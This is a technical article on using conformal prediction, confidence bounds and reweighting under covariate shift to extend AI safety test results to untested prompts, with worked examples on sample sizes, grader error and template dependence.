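# Conformal prediction and statistical guarantees for extending AI test results to similar inputs

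## What a conformal guarantee says about an untested input

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that attach an error rate to a claim about a case nobody has observed yet. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed it from the late 1990s onward. It is usually used to put a margin around a forecast. For example, if a model predicts tomorrow's river level, the method widens that single number into a range that contains the true level with, say, 90% probability. The guarantee holds no matter how few past cases there are, and it needs no assumption about how the forecasting model works. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) explains that a poor model makes the ranges wide but doesn't invalidate the error rate.

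The same method applies to tests of an AI model's behaviour. Suppose an evaluator sends a language model 999 prompts, and a grader (a person or a second model) gives each response a severity score, with higher scores for worse responses. Users will mostly type prompts that weren't tested, so the evaluator wants to state a score that the response to the next prompt will exceed at most 5% of the time. Conformal prediction supplies that score, provided that the next prompt relates to the tested ones in the right way.

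### The procedure and its terms

The 999 prompts with known results are the tested inputs, which statisticians call the calibration set. Each input and its outcome get a nonconformity score, a number that is higher when the outcome is worse or more unusual. Here the score can be the grader's severity rating. The method returns a threshold, and coverage is the probability that the new input's score is at or below it. The miscoverage level, alpha, is the probability of exceeding the threshold that the evaluator is willing to accept.

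A conformal guarantee requires the tested and new inputs to be exchangeable, which means that reordering them, along with their outcomes, does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. So are random draws without replacement from a fixed pool, such as a log of past user prompts, even though those draws are not independent.

Most practical work uses split conformal prediction, which builds the scoring rule on one part of the data and sets the threshold on a separate part.

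1. Fix the scoring rule, using only data that will play no part in the later steps.
2. Run the model on the n tested inputs and compute their scores.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ (the brackets mean "round up"). If k comes out larger than n, set the threshold to infinity.
4. For a new input, claim that its score will not exceed the threshold. Equivalently, give as the prediction set all outcomes whose score would be at or below it.

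With 999 tested prompts and an alpha of 5%, k is 1,000 × 0.95 = 950. The evaluator takes the 950th smallest severity, leaving 49 tested prompts above it.

Using raw severity as the score gives every new prompt the same limit. An evaluator with a model that predicts severity from the prompt can instead use the actual severity minus the predicted severity as the score. The limit for a new prompt is then its predicted severity plus the threshold, so prompts that look innocuous get lower limits. Both scores give the same guarantee, but the choice between them strongly affects how useful the limits are.

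### Why the threshold works

The proof rests on a short result about ranks. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, state it as a quantile lemma. Take exchangeable scores $V_1, \ldots, V_{n+1}$, the last belonging to the new input, and any level $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Then

$$P\big(V_{n+1} \le \text{Quantile}(\beta;\, V_1, \ldots, V_n, \infty)\big) \ge \beta.$$

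The infinity stands in for the new score $V_{n+1}$, which the evaluator does not have. The new score exceeds the quantile of the list with infinity exactly when it exceeds the quantile of the complete list of n+1 real scores. This holds because swapping $V_{n+1}$ for infinity when it already lies above the quantile only moves a value from one place above the quantile to another, which leaves the quantile unchanged.

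The new score is at or below the quantile of the complete list exactly when it ranks among the $\lceil \beta(n+1) \rceil$ smallest of the n+1 scores. If the scores are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank, so the probability of this is $\lceil \beta(n+1) \rceil/(n+1)$. That is at least $\beta$ and exceeds it by no more than 1/(n+1). Setting $\beta = 1-\alpha$ gives the guarantee.

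In the example, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores, and 950 of those ranks put it at or below the threshold, so coverage is exactly 95%. The argument doesn't depend on how the language model works, so the result holds even for a model that nobody understands.

Tied scores can push coverage above its target, and they are common in AI testing because many graders use coarse scales. For instance, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used an automated judge with five possible scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. If 970 of 999 responses score 0, the 950th smallest score is also 0, and the evaluator claims that the next response will score 0 with probability at least 95%. This claim is valid, but the true probability is probably closer to 97%.

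### How much the result depends on the prompts in the test

The 95% is an average over both the random choice of the 999 test prompts and the random choice of the next prompt. After testing, the evaluator has one set of 999 and one threshold, which may by chance be a little too high or too low. The same threshold applies to every later prompt, so an unlucky test set affects them all.

If the prompts are independent draws from one population, the size of this effect can be calculated exactly. Given the threshold, coverage is F evaluated at the threshold, where F is the cumulative distribution function of scores in the population. For a continuous score, applying F to each tested score gives uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, so coverage has the same distribution as the 950th smallest of 999 independent uniform numbers. This is a Beta(950, 50) distribution, with mean 0.95 and variance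 $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$. The standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points, and about 19 test sets in 20 give a true coverage between 93.6% and 96.3%.

A little under half of all test sets give coverage below 95%. An evaluator who wants a stronger guarantee can set a higher threshold. With 999 tests, using the 961st smallest score instead of the 950th gives at least 95% confidence that true coverage is 95% or more. This raises the threshold only slightly, but with few tests the increase can be large.

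The Beta result needs independent draws. Exchangeability is enough for the average guarantee, but Angelopoulos and colleagues note in their textbook that it does not ensure that coverage on a particular test set is close to the target.

### How many tests a rare harm needs

Suppose the evaluator wants alpha of 1 in 2,000 with the same 999 prompts. Then k is 1,000 and there is no 1,000th tested score, so the threshold is infinite, which satisfies the guarantee but has no practical use. This is unavoidable because, by the rank argument, the next score has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the largest of the whole group, which is more than alpha allows, and the 999 tested scores place no limit on how large it could be. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) describes the same problem in flood forecasting, where safety rules can demand very small failure probabilities.

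A finite threshold therefore needs at least 1/alpha − 1 tests, which is 9,999 for a harm that may occur once in 10,000 prompts and 999,999 for one that may occur once in a million. With the minimum number of tests, the threshold is the worst score seen, which varies a lot between test sets. With 999 independent tests, for example, a new prompt exceeds the worst tested score 0.1% of the time on average, but for one test set in 20 the true rate is above 0.3%.

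Pasche and colleagues offer a way past the limit. They fit the generalised Pareto distribution, a curve from extreme value theory, to the highest scores and extend it beyond the data to find the threshold. To be cautious, they use the upper end of a confidence interval for the extrapolated quantile. The coverage guarantee then holds if that interval is correct, which theory supports only approximately, for large samples and under conditions on the tail. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, a 2026 paper, also describes the method's coverage as asymptotic and dependent on assumptions. Giving up an exact guarantee seems reasonable for river levels, but a grader that gives only five values leaves hardly any tail to fit.

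A conformal guarantee also depends on what counts as one test. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. With a single response per request, generated by always taking the most probable next word, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, it produced at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%. A conformal threshold computed from one response per prompt covers only one response to the next prompt, produced under the same sampling settings. To cover a user who presses "regenerate" a thousand times, the evaluator would have to score each tested prompt by the worst of a thousand responses.

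Their paper also gives a way to measure rare harms within a single prompt using fewer responses. They steer the model towards unsafe answers, sample from the steered version and reweight the results, and can then estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. A claim about new prompts still needs enough prompts, though, and they found that harmless rewording could shift the harm probability by several orders of magnitude.

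### Yes-or-no failures

Many tests record only whether a response broke the rule, not how severely. A threshold can then take only two values and is of little help. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a version of conformal prediction that fits these tests better. It applies where the developer can adjust a setting, such as the strictness of a filter that blocks suspicious responses.

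Call the dial setting $\lambda$, with larger values stricter. For each tested prompt, the loss $L_i(\lambda)$ is 1 if a harmful response gets through at that setting and 0 otherwise. More generally the loss can be any number up to a maximum B. The method picks the laxest setting that satisfies

$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \cdots + L_n(\lambda)}{n+1} + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The expected loss on the next prompt is then at most alpha. With 999 tested prompts and an alpha of 1%, the filter may let through at most 9 harmful responses, because (9 + 1)/1,000 is 1%.

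The extra B/(n+1) assumes the maximum loss, B, for the unseen prompt, so the chosen setting is at least as strict as the one the developer would pick if they knew the new prompt's result. At that second setting, the average loss over all n+1 prompts is at most alpha, so by exchangeability the new prompt's expected loss is also at most alpha. A stricter setting cannot raise it. If the loss is 1 when the score exceeds $\lambda$ and 0 otherwise, the rule reduces to split conformal prediction. With alpha at 5%, up to 49 of the 999 tested scores may lie above the threshold, since (49 + 1)/1,000 is 5%.

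The proof requires that the strictest setting meet the target, which a filter that blocks everything does, and that the loss on a prompt never rise as the setting gets stricter. The second condition seems safe for a simple blocking filter, but much less so for a "caution level" in the model's instructions, where more caution may occasionally produce a worse answer. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a loss that violates this condition and drives the expected loss almost to its maximum. Replacing the loss at each setting with the worst loss found at that setting or any stricter one restores the condition.

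The guarantee again holds on average over test sets. In an experiment on finding tumours in medical images, with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10% missed tumour area, the missed area averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data. The standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%.

Often the model is fixed, with no setting to adjust, and it has passed every test. If the prompts are exchangeable, the probability of seeing no failure in n tests and then a failure on the next prompt is still at most 1/(n+1). That outcome requires exactly one failure among the n+1 prompts, and a single failure is equally likely to fall in any position, so it comes last with probability 1/(n+1). A pool of 1,000 prompts with exactly one that fails, tested in random order, reaches the bound, because the chance of 999 passes followed by the failure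 is 1 in 1,000.

The bound applies to the probability, as calculated before testing begins, that a model passes 999 tests and then fails the next one, so it doesn't imply that a model that has already passed 999 tests has a failure rate of at most 0.1%. For example, a model that fails independently on 1% of prompts has about a 4 in 100,000 chance of passing 999 tests in a row. If it does pass them, its chance of failing on the next prompt is still 1%, which is ten times higher than 0.1%. The bound holds for this model only because the model is so unlikely to pass all 999 tests.

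A claim about the failure rate itself needs a confidence bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method for counts of independent yes-or-no trials. After n trials without a failure, the interval's upper end is $1-(\delta/2)^{1/n}$, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true rate. The paper applies the interval to repeated responses to one fixed prompt, but the arithmetic is the same for independently drawn prompts with one response each. For 999 tests without a failure and $\delta$ of 5%, the upper end is 0.37%, or 0.30% if the evaluator needs only an upper limit and assigns the full 5% to it. An evaluator publishing a failure rate should use one of these figures, not 0.1%.

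| Tolerated rate | Tests for a finite conformal threshold | Clean tests for 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |
| 0.0001% | 999,999 | 2,995,731 |

### Test sets that break exchangeability

All of this depends on exchangeability, which real test sets often lack, commonly because their prompts come from templates. Benchmark developers tend to write a modest number of templates and fill in the blanks, and responses to prompts from the same template resemble each other. A standard correction for this, the design effect, is described in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). It divides the number of prompts by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of prompts per template and $\rho$ is the correlation of results within a template. This gives the effective sample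 size, which is the number of independent tests that would carry about as much information. If the 999 prompts come from 111 templates with nine prompts each, and the correlation is 0.5, the effective sample size is about 200.

The damage to a conformal threshold depends on alpha. In the extreme case, all nine prompts from a template get the same score and the next prompt comes from a new template. At alpha = 0.05, the threshold is the 950th smallest of 999 scores, which is now the 106th smallest of 111 template scores. Coverage is then 106/112, or 94.6%, instead of 95%. This average loss is small, but the standard deviation across test sets triples to about 2.1 points. The loss is severe at alpha = 0.001, where the threshold is the highest of the 999 scores. A new prompt should exceed it 0.1% of the time but does so 1/112 of the time, or 0.9%.

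The safest repair is to treat each template as one unit with one score, and accept that n is 111. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) does this for its own statistics. It groups a prompt, its paraphrases and all responses to them into one cluster, which reduces 195 prompt identifiers to 75 distinct prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that account for clusters, such as several questions about one passage of text. These standard errors help with average scores but do not repair a conformal threshold. Switching to an exact Clopper-Pearson interval does not help either, because it also assumes independent questions, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out.

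Repeated responses to the same prompt raise the same problem. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2 reported four failures on 328 prompts, with five responses sampled per prompt. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the failure rate per prompt. Users care about the rate per response, which, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, can't be calculated from the published numbers. Treating the 1,640 responses as independent tests would also be wrong, because responses to the same prompt can fail together, as about half did in one flagged case.

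Selection after seeing results does a different kind of harm. An evaluator who drops prompts as "unfair" because the model failed on them lowers the threshold, and new prompts will exceed it more often than alpha. Red-teamers, who search for inputs that make a model misbehave, do the reverse. Their prompts often grow iteratively around a known weakness, a source of dependence that *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) describes. The resulting threshold may be far too high for ordinary users and still too low for an attacker with a new idea. Choosing the scoring rule after the fact also counts as selection. In an exercise in their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues have the user compute two thresholds from two predictive models and keep the model with the smaller error on the calibration data. The coverage guarantee is gone, even if the data are perfectly exchangeable.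 The remedy is to make all such choices on separate data. (If only the mix of prompts changes, a situation called covariate shift, reweighting can sometimes restore the guarantee.)

If the developer changes the model after the test, the 999 scores come from the old model and the next score comes from the new one, so the order of the scores matters and exchangeability fails. A new system prompt, sampling setting or grader version has the same effect. Rerunning the old prompts on the new model fixes this only if the developer kept those prompts out of training. A model that has trained on its test prompts will probably do better on them than on fresh ones, which would make the threshold too low. For a product that changes every few weeks, this may be the hardest condition to meet.

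### Errors in the grader

The guarantee applies to the score the grader produced. Nazeri and colleagues define an output as harmful if an oracle labels it harmful, and the oracle may be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. Angell and colleagues count a response as harmful when their judge gives it 0.75 or more. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) uses calibration to bound how many responses a model will give before an unsafe one, so it also depends on a rule for what is unsafe.

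Running more tests does not remove the grader's errors. The probability that the next response is actually harmful is at most alpha plus the probability that it is harmful but the grader scores it at or below the threshold. If alpha is 1% and the grader misses harm in 2% of all responses, the upper bound is 3%. Estimating that 2% requires a separate check against careful human judgement, and when the harm is rare, this check has too few harmful cases, just as the test does.

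### Marginal and conditional coverage

Even with a perfect grader and exchangeable prompts, the 95% is marginal coverage, which is an average over all inputs that might come next. Conditional coverage is the probability for one given input, or for one kind of input. The two can differ greatly. Suppose 90% of prompts are everyday requests, which never exceed the threshold, and 10% are medical questions, half of which do. Marginal coverage is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%, as guaranteed, but coverage for medical questions is only 50%.

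If the kinds of input are few and fixed in advance, the evaluator can give each kind its own guarantee by computing a separate threshold from the tested prompts of that kind. Each kind then needs enough tests. At an alpha of 5%, a finite threshold for medical prompts requires at least 19 tested medical prompts, and with 99 the threshold would be the 95th smallest medical score. But when inputs vary continuously, no method can guarantee conditional coverage for every individual input without further assumptions, unless its limits are too wide to be useful.

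## Reweighting test results when the mix of inputs changes

An evaluator often tests one mix of prompts and then releases the model to users who send another. Suppose the evaluator draws 999 test prompts from a population in which 90% are ordinary questions and 10% require the model to use a tool, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. The sample contains 900 ordinary prompts and 99 tool-use prompts. With alpha at 2%, the conformal threshold is the 980th smallest severity score. Of the 19 prompts that score above it, 9 are ordinary and 10 require tools.

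After release, half of all prompts involve tools. In the test, 1% of ordinary prompts and about 10% of tool-use prompts exceeded the threshold. If those rates hold, about 5.5% of deployed prompts will exceed it, nearly three times the rate the evaluator was willing to accept. The rate is higher because tool-use prompts made up a smaller share of the test than of deployment, not because the model got worse.

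Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a change in the mix of inputs by counting each tested prompt more or less heavily, depending on how common its kind is after release. Tibshirani and colleagues introduced the method in 2019 and proved that it restores the coverage guarantee for any number of tests if the evaluator knows exactly how the mix has changed.

### The weighted threshold

The method assumes covariate shift, which means the mix of inputs changes while the distribution of outcomes for any given input stays the same. P is the distribution of inputs in the test, and Q is their distribution after release. The tested inputs $X_1, \ldots, X_n$ are independent draws from P, and the new input is an independent draw from Q. The density ratio $w(x)$ is how likely input x is under Q divided by how likely it is under P. In the example, it is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for an ordinary prompt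 and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for a tool-use prompt.

When a new input x arrives, tested input i receives the share

$$p_i(x) = \frac{w(X_i)}{w(X_1) + \cdots + w(X_n) + w(x)},$$

and the new input receives the share $p_{n+1}(x)$, which has w(x) in the numerator. As in the unweighted method, infinity stands in for the unknown new score, and it carries this share. The threshold t(x) is the smallest tested score such that the tested inputs at or below it hold a combined share of at least $1-\alpha$. If no tested score satisfies this, the threshold is infinite. The theorem then states that the new score $V_{n+1}$ satisfies

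$$P\big(V_{n+1} \le t(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

With equal weights, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. The weights only need to be correct up to a constant factor, because the factor cancels when the weights are converted to shares.

| | Ordinary | Tool use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested prompts | 900 | 99 | 999 |
| Weight of each prompt | 0.56 | 5 | |
| Combined weight | 500 | 495 | 995 |
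| Prompts above the old threshold | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Their combined weight | 5 | 50 | 55 |

The unweighted exceedance rate is 19/999, or 1.9%, but the weighted rate is 55/995, or 5.5%, so the old threshold is too low even for an alpha of 5%. When the new prompt involves tools, the total weight including that prompt is 1,000, so a weight of at most 50 may lie above the threshold at this alpha. The new prompt's weight of 5 counts toward this limit, leaving 45 for the tested prompts. The evaluator could meet this limit by raising the threshold until 9 ordinary and 8 tool-use prompts remain above it. Returning to the original 2% would require a higher threshold, for example one with 9 ordinary and 2 tool-use prompts above it.

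The threshold can differ from one new prompt to the next, since a new ordinary prompt has a weight of only 0.56. The threshold also becomes infinite at a higher alpha for a heavily weighted input. A tool-use prompt holds 5/1,000 of the total weight, so it has no finite threshold at any alpha below 0.5%. Without a shift, the same 999 tests would give a finite threshold at an alpha as low as 0.1%.

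The share at infinity matters most when there are few tests. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives an example with ten tests, equal weights and a 90% target. Without the share at infinity, the threshold is the ninth smallest score and coverage is 9/11, or 82%. As the number of tests grows, the new input's own weight becomes negligible if the density ratio has finite variance.

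### Why these weights work

The proof generalises the rank argument for exchangeable data. Suppose the n tested inputs and the new one are shuffled together with their outcomes. If they are exchangeable, each of the n+1 inputs is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, each input's probability of being the new one is proportional to its density ratio, so inputs that are more common after release than in testing are more likely to be the new one.

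Let f(z) be the density of an input-outcome pair z under the test distribution. After release its density is w(x)f(z), because the outcome part is the same in both distributions and only the input part changes. If pair i is the new one, the joint density of the whole pile is therefore $f(z_1) \cdots f(z_{n+1})$ multiplied by $w(x_i)$. The long product is the same whichever pair is new, so it cancels:

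$$P(\text{pair } i \text{ is the new one} \mid \text{the pile}) = \frac{w(x_i)}{w(x_1) + \cdots + w(x_{n+1})}.$$

In a pile of 900 ordinary and 100 tool-use prompts, each tool-use prompt has a 0.5% chance of being the new one, and each ordinary prompt has a 0.056% chance. Together, the 100 tool-use prompts have a 50% chance, which matches their share of the deployed mix.

So, given the pile, the new score is a random draw from the pile's scores with these probabilities. It lies at or below the $1-\alpha$ quantile of that weighted distribution with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Replacing the unknown new score with infinity when computing the quantile does not change whether the actual new score exceeds it, for the same reason as in the unweighted proof. Averaging over all possible piles gives the theorem.

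Tibshirani and colleagues call the property behind this argument weighted exchangeability. Data have it if their joint density factorises as

$$w_1(z_1) \cdots w_{n+1}(z_{n+1}) \cdot g(z_1, \ldots, z_{n+1}),$$

where g does not depend on the order of its arguments. Ordinary exchangeability is the case in which every $w_i$ equals 1, and under covariate shift only the last one differs from 1. The definition also permits some dependence between the data points. For arbitrary weight functions, though, the probabilities involve a sum over all orderings of the data, which is rarely feasible to compute. Covariate shift is the convenient case where the sum collapses to the simple fraction above.

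The limit of 1/(n+1) on how far coverage can exceed its target does not generally hold for the weighted version, because a single input can carry a large share of the weight. In the example, the excess can reach about 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.1 without weights. Li (2026), in *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, proves that randomisation makes coverage exactly $1-\alpha$ when the ratio is known. The rule counts only a random fraction of the weight of the new input and any tested input tied with it. Because of this randomness, two evaluators with identical data may state different limits, which could be awkward in a safety report.

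### What reweighting costs

After reweighting, 99 tool-use prompts determine half of the result, so the test carries less information than its size suggests. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(w(X_1) + \cdots + w(X_n)\big)^2}{w(X_1)^2 + \cdots + w(X_n)^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are equal. In the example it is 995² divided by 2,753, or about 360, so the 999 tests are roughly as informative as 360 prompts drawn from the deployed mix.

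Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by NASA airfoils, each described by five features such as frequency and angle of attack. In each of 5,000 trials, they split the data at random, using a quarter to fit a linear regression that predicts the noise level, a quarter as the calibration set, and half to check coverage. They used the absolute error of the prediction as the score and set the target coverage at 90%. To create a covariate shift, they resampled the half used to check coverage with probabilities that favoured low frequencies and high values of a thickness measure. Because they chose these probabilities, they knew the true weights.

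Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of the measurements on average without a shift, but only 82.2% on the shifted data. Weighting with the true density ratio brought coverage back to 90.8%. Weights estimated from the data, by either logistic regression or random forests, gave 91.0%. This setting favoured logistic regression, because the shift built into the data had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes.

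Coverage varied more between trials with the weighted method on shifted data than with the unweighted method on unshifted data. To find out why, the researchers ran the unweighted method on unshifted data using only as many calibration points as the effective sample size. The spread in coverage was almost identical, so in this experiment the smaller effective sample accounted for the extra variation. The weighted intervals were also longer than those from the unweighted method with the reduced sample. The regression had been fitted to the old mix, and reweighting the calibration set does not improve its predictions on the new mix.

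### Conditions on the inputs and the outcomes

The theorem requires overlap, meaning that any kind of input users send must have had some chance of appearing in the test. Suppose the test population had contained no tool-use prompts. Their density ratio would be 0.5 divided by zero, and reweighting the ordinary prompts could not replace the missing data. Ordinary prompts exceed the old threshold 1% of the time, but the rate for tool use could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the deployed rate could be anywhere between 0.5% and 50.5%. An evaluator who overlooks the problem and normalises the weights of the ordinary prompts will report 1%.

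Overlap can also hold formally but help little. If tool use made up 0.1% of the test population, each tool-use prompt would have a weight of 500. More than a third of test sets of 999 prompts would contain no tool-use prompts, and a set with exactly one would have an effective sample size of about four. At an alpha of 5%, a new tool-use prompt would get a finite threshold only if at least 19 of the tested prompts involved tools, but the expected number is one. The method would therefore return an infinite threshold for nearly every tool-use prompt, and the guarantee holds only because it does so.

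The distribution of outcomes for a given input must also stay the same. Suppose the test used simulated tools that returned clean results, while the live tools return web pages written by strangers. The share of tool-use prompts that exceed the old threshold might then rise from 10% to 30%, raising the deployed rate to 15.5%. The weighted estimate would still be 5.5%, because the weights depend only on the inputs and the scores all come from the simulated tools.

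A change within a group causes the same problem. A weight of 5 for every tool-use prompt is right only if tool-use prompts after release resemble those in the test. If most of the tested prompts asked for the weather and most prompts after release ask to delete files, the two kinds of request have different true density ratios and need different weights.

If the mix within each group stays the same, the evaluator needs only the group shares to compute the weights. Tibshirani and colleagues illustrate this with two hospitals. Hospital A has measured an outcome that is costly to measure, and hospital B wants prediction intervals for its own patients without revealing which of them have a sensitive attribute. Hospital B sends hospital A each patient's other characteristics, but only the overall fraction of patients who have the attribute. If those other characteristics have the same distribution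 at both hospitals among patients with the attribute, and likewise among patients without it, this fraction is enough to determine the density ratio. In the tool-use example, a company could let an outside evaluator reweight a test by publishing the share of its traffic that involves tools, without handing over any user's prompts.

An evaluator who can grade some deployed responses can check these assumptions. Pournaderi proposes comparing the weighted distribution of the test scores with the unweighted distribution of scores from a small graded sample of deployed inputs. If the density ratio is right and outcomes have not changed, both estimate the same distribution. A version of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between them. A significant gap is evidence against at least one of the assumptions, but the lack of one does not confirm them. The check is weak with 100 graded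 responses. Even if the weighted distribution were known exactly, the gap would have to be nearly 14 percentage points for the standard version of the test to reject at the 5% level, so it could easily miss the ten-point gap in the simulated-tools example. With several hundred graded responses, the evaluator could compute a threshold directly from them and would hardly need the old test scores.

### Coverage for one particular test set

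Coverage varies from one test set to another even without a shift, and reweighting usually makes it vary more. In *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, Pournaderi and Xiang (2024) targeted 80% coverage on four public datasets and found that the distribution of coverage across test sets had heavier tails with weights than without.

With 999 tests and an alpha of 5%, the standard deviation of coverage was about 0.7 percentage points without a shift, and putting the effective sample size of 360 into the same formula gives 1.15 points. Pournaderi proves that this shortcut is correct for large samples when the weights are unrelated to whether a score exceeds the threshold. In general the variance is approximately $\sigma^2/n$ with

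$$\sigma^2 = \alpha^2 K^2 + (1-2\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_Q\big[w(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{V > q\}\big].$$

Here $K^2$ is the average of $w(X)^2$ in the test population (2.78 in the example), q is the score that deployed inputs exceed with probability alpha, and the expectation adds up the weights of the deployed inputs whose scores exceed q. Variance is therefore higher when the inputs with bad scores also have large weights.

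This happens in the example. If 1% of ordinary and 9% of tool-use prompts exceed q, the standard deviation is about 1.5 points, the same as 224 unweighted tests would give. If instead 10% of ordinary prompts and no tool-use prompts exceeded it, the standard deviation would be under 0.6 points, lower than with no shift, even though the effective sample size is still 360. The unfavourable case seems more likely in practice, because developers tend to worry about a shift when the growing kind of input is also the riskier one.

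Some evaluators will want a limit that holds for, say, 95% of test sets. Pournaderi and Xiang derived such bounds for weighted conformal prediction when the density ratio never exceeds a known maximum B. Their main bound on the extra miscoverage shrinks with the square root of the number of tests, but it contains an unknown constant, so an evaluator cannot compute a threshold from it.

Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, removes the constant with a short argument. If the weighted threshold is so low that miscoverage exceeds $\alpha + \gamma$, then the tested inputs below one fixed score must hold more than their fair share of the weight. That event concerns a single average of independent, bounded numbers, so a standard inequality applies:

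$$P(\text{miscoverage} > \alpha + \gamma) \le \exp(-2n\gamma^2/B^2).$$

A sharper version of the inequality also uses the variance of those numbers. With B = 4, alpha at 5% and 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about 9,600 tests to get a finite threshold from the simple inequality and about 1,100 to get one from the sharper version.

The most refined of these bounds depends on how large the weights are across the most heavily weighted 5% of deployed inputs. Under this bound, the evaluator in the tool-use example must aim for 98.9% coverage to be 95% confident of at least 95%. Only about 11 of the 995 units of weight may then lie above the threshold, which is roughly two tool-use prompts. Without a shift, aiming for 96.1% would have been enough. Part of this difference arises because the inequality is loose. In Pournaderi's experiments, the safety margin was about 2.5 standard deviations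 of coverage, but 1.65 would have been enough if the evaluator had known the exact distribution.

Discarding some of the data sometimes works better. Park and colleagues proposed a method that keeps each tested input with probability w/B, which makes the kept inputs a random sample from the deployed mix. In the example, it would keep every tool-use prompt and about one ordinary prompt in nine, leaving roughly 199. Under an exact Clopper-Pearson bound, 4 of those 199 can exceed the threshold. Each kept prompt represents about 5 units of weight, so this allows about 20 units above the threshold instead of 11. The drawback is that the result is again random, because two evaluators would keep different prompts.

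The better method depends on how much of the deployed traffic has large weights. Pournaderi also considers a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the tested population and 1% of the deployed one, with everything else unchanged. Its members have a weight of about 21, so the discarding method would keep only about 5% of the tests. Weighting all the tests makes much better use of the data in this case, because 99% of deployed inputs have a weight close to 1.

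No rule for choosing a single threshold can fully avoid the error that a shift adds. For any such rule, Pournaderi constructs score distributions for which coverage misses its target, with probability at least 1/4, by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{K^2\alpha(1-\alpha)/n}$. If $K^2$ is infinite, which can happen when a few inputs are extremely rare in the test and much less rare after release, more testing reduces the error only slowly. In one class of such shifts, Pournaderi finds that the error can shrink in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of tests, or even more slowly. At the cube-root rate, halving the error takes eight times as many tests, instead of the usual four.

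## Estimating the density ratio and what errors cost

The weighted threshold has an exact guarantee only if the evaluator knows the density ratio, which nobody knows for real prompts. The evaluator can estimate it from the tested inputs and a log of prompts that users send after release. The logged prompts don't need grades, because the ratio depends only on inputs. Before launch, the evaluator has to use a substitute for the log, such as traffic from a trial release.

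### Turning a classifier into a density ratio

A common method is to pool the two samples and train a classifier, such as logistic regression, to guess where each input came from. Let $\eta(x)$ be the classifier's probability that input x is a deployed one. The density ratio is the odds, corrected for the sizes of the two samples:

$$w(x) = \frac{n_{\text{tested}}}{n_{\text{deployed}}} \cdot \frac{\eta(x)}{1-\eta(x)}.$$

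In the tool-use example, 10% of tested and 50% of deployed prompts require tools. A pool of 1,000 tested and 1,000 deployed prompts contains about 100 tested and 500 deployed tool-use prompts. A good classifier gives a tool-use prompt a 500/600 probability of coming from deployment, so the odds are 500 to 100, or 5. For ordinary prompts, the odds are 500 to 900, or about 0.56. These odds equal the correct density ratios.

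Converting probabilities to odds magnifies small errors when the probability is near 1. If a classifier outputs 0.995 where 0.99 is correct, the weight roughly doubles, from 99 to 199. The choice of features can also cause errors. A classifier given only whether a prompt requires tools will miss a change from weather queries to file deletions. One given the full text may separate the samples almost perfectly by using a template phrase that no user writes. New prompts then get enormous weights compared with the tested ones, and the threshold becomes infinite.

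*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) estimates the density ratio with a small classifier whose only inputs are the lengths of the prompt and response and summary statistics of an automatic factuality score. The method then resamples the calibration set according to the estimated ratios. Such a classifier is easy to fit, but the resampling corrects only for changes that those few inputs reflect.

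### The coverage lost to a wrong ratio

Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, bound the damage from an estimated ratio $\hat w$. They fit it on data separate from the calibration set. If $\hat w$ and the true ratio w both average 1 over the test population, then

$$\text{coverage} \ge 1-\alpha-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big|\hat w(X)-w(X)\big|.$$

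Weighting with $\hat w$ gives a valid guarantee for the deployed mix for which $\hat w$ would be the correct ratio. The total variation distance between that mix and the real one is half the mean absolute error. This distance is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two mixes, so the probability of exceeding the threshold differs by at most this much.

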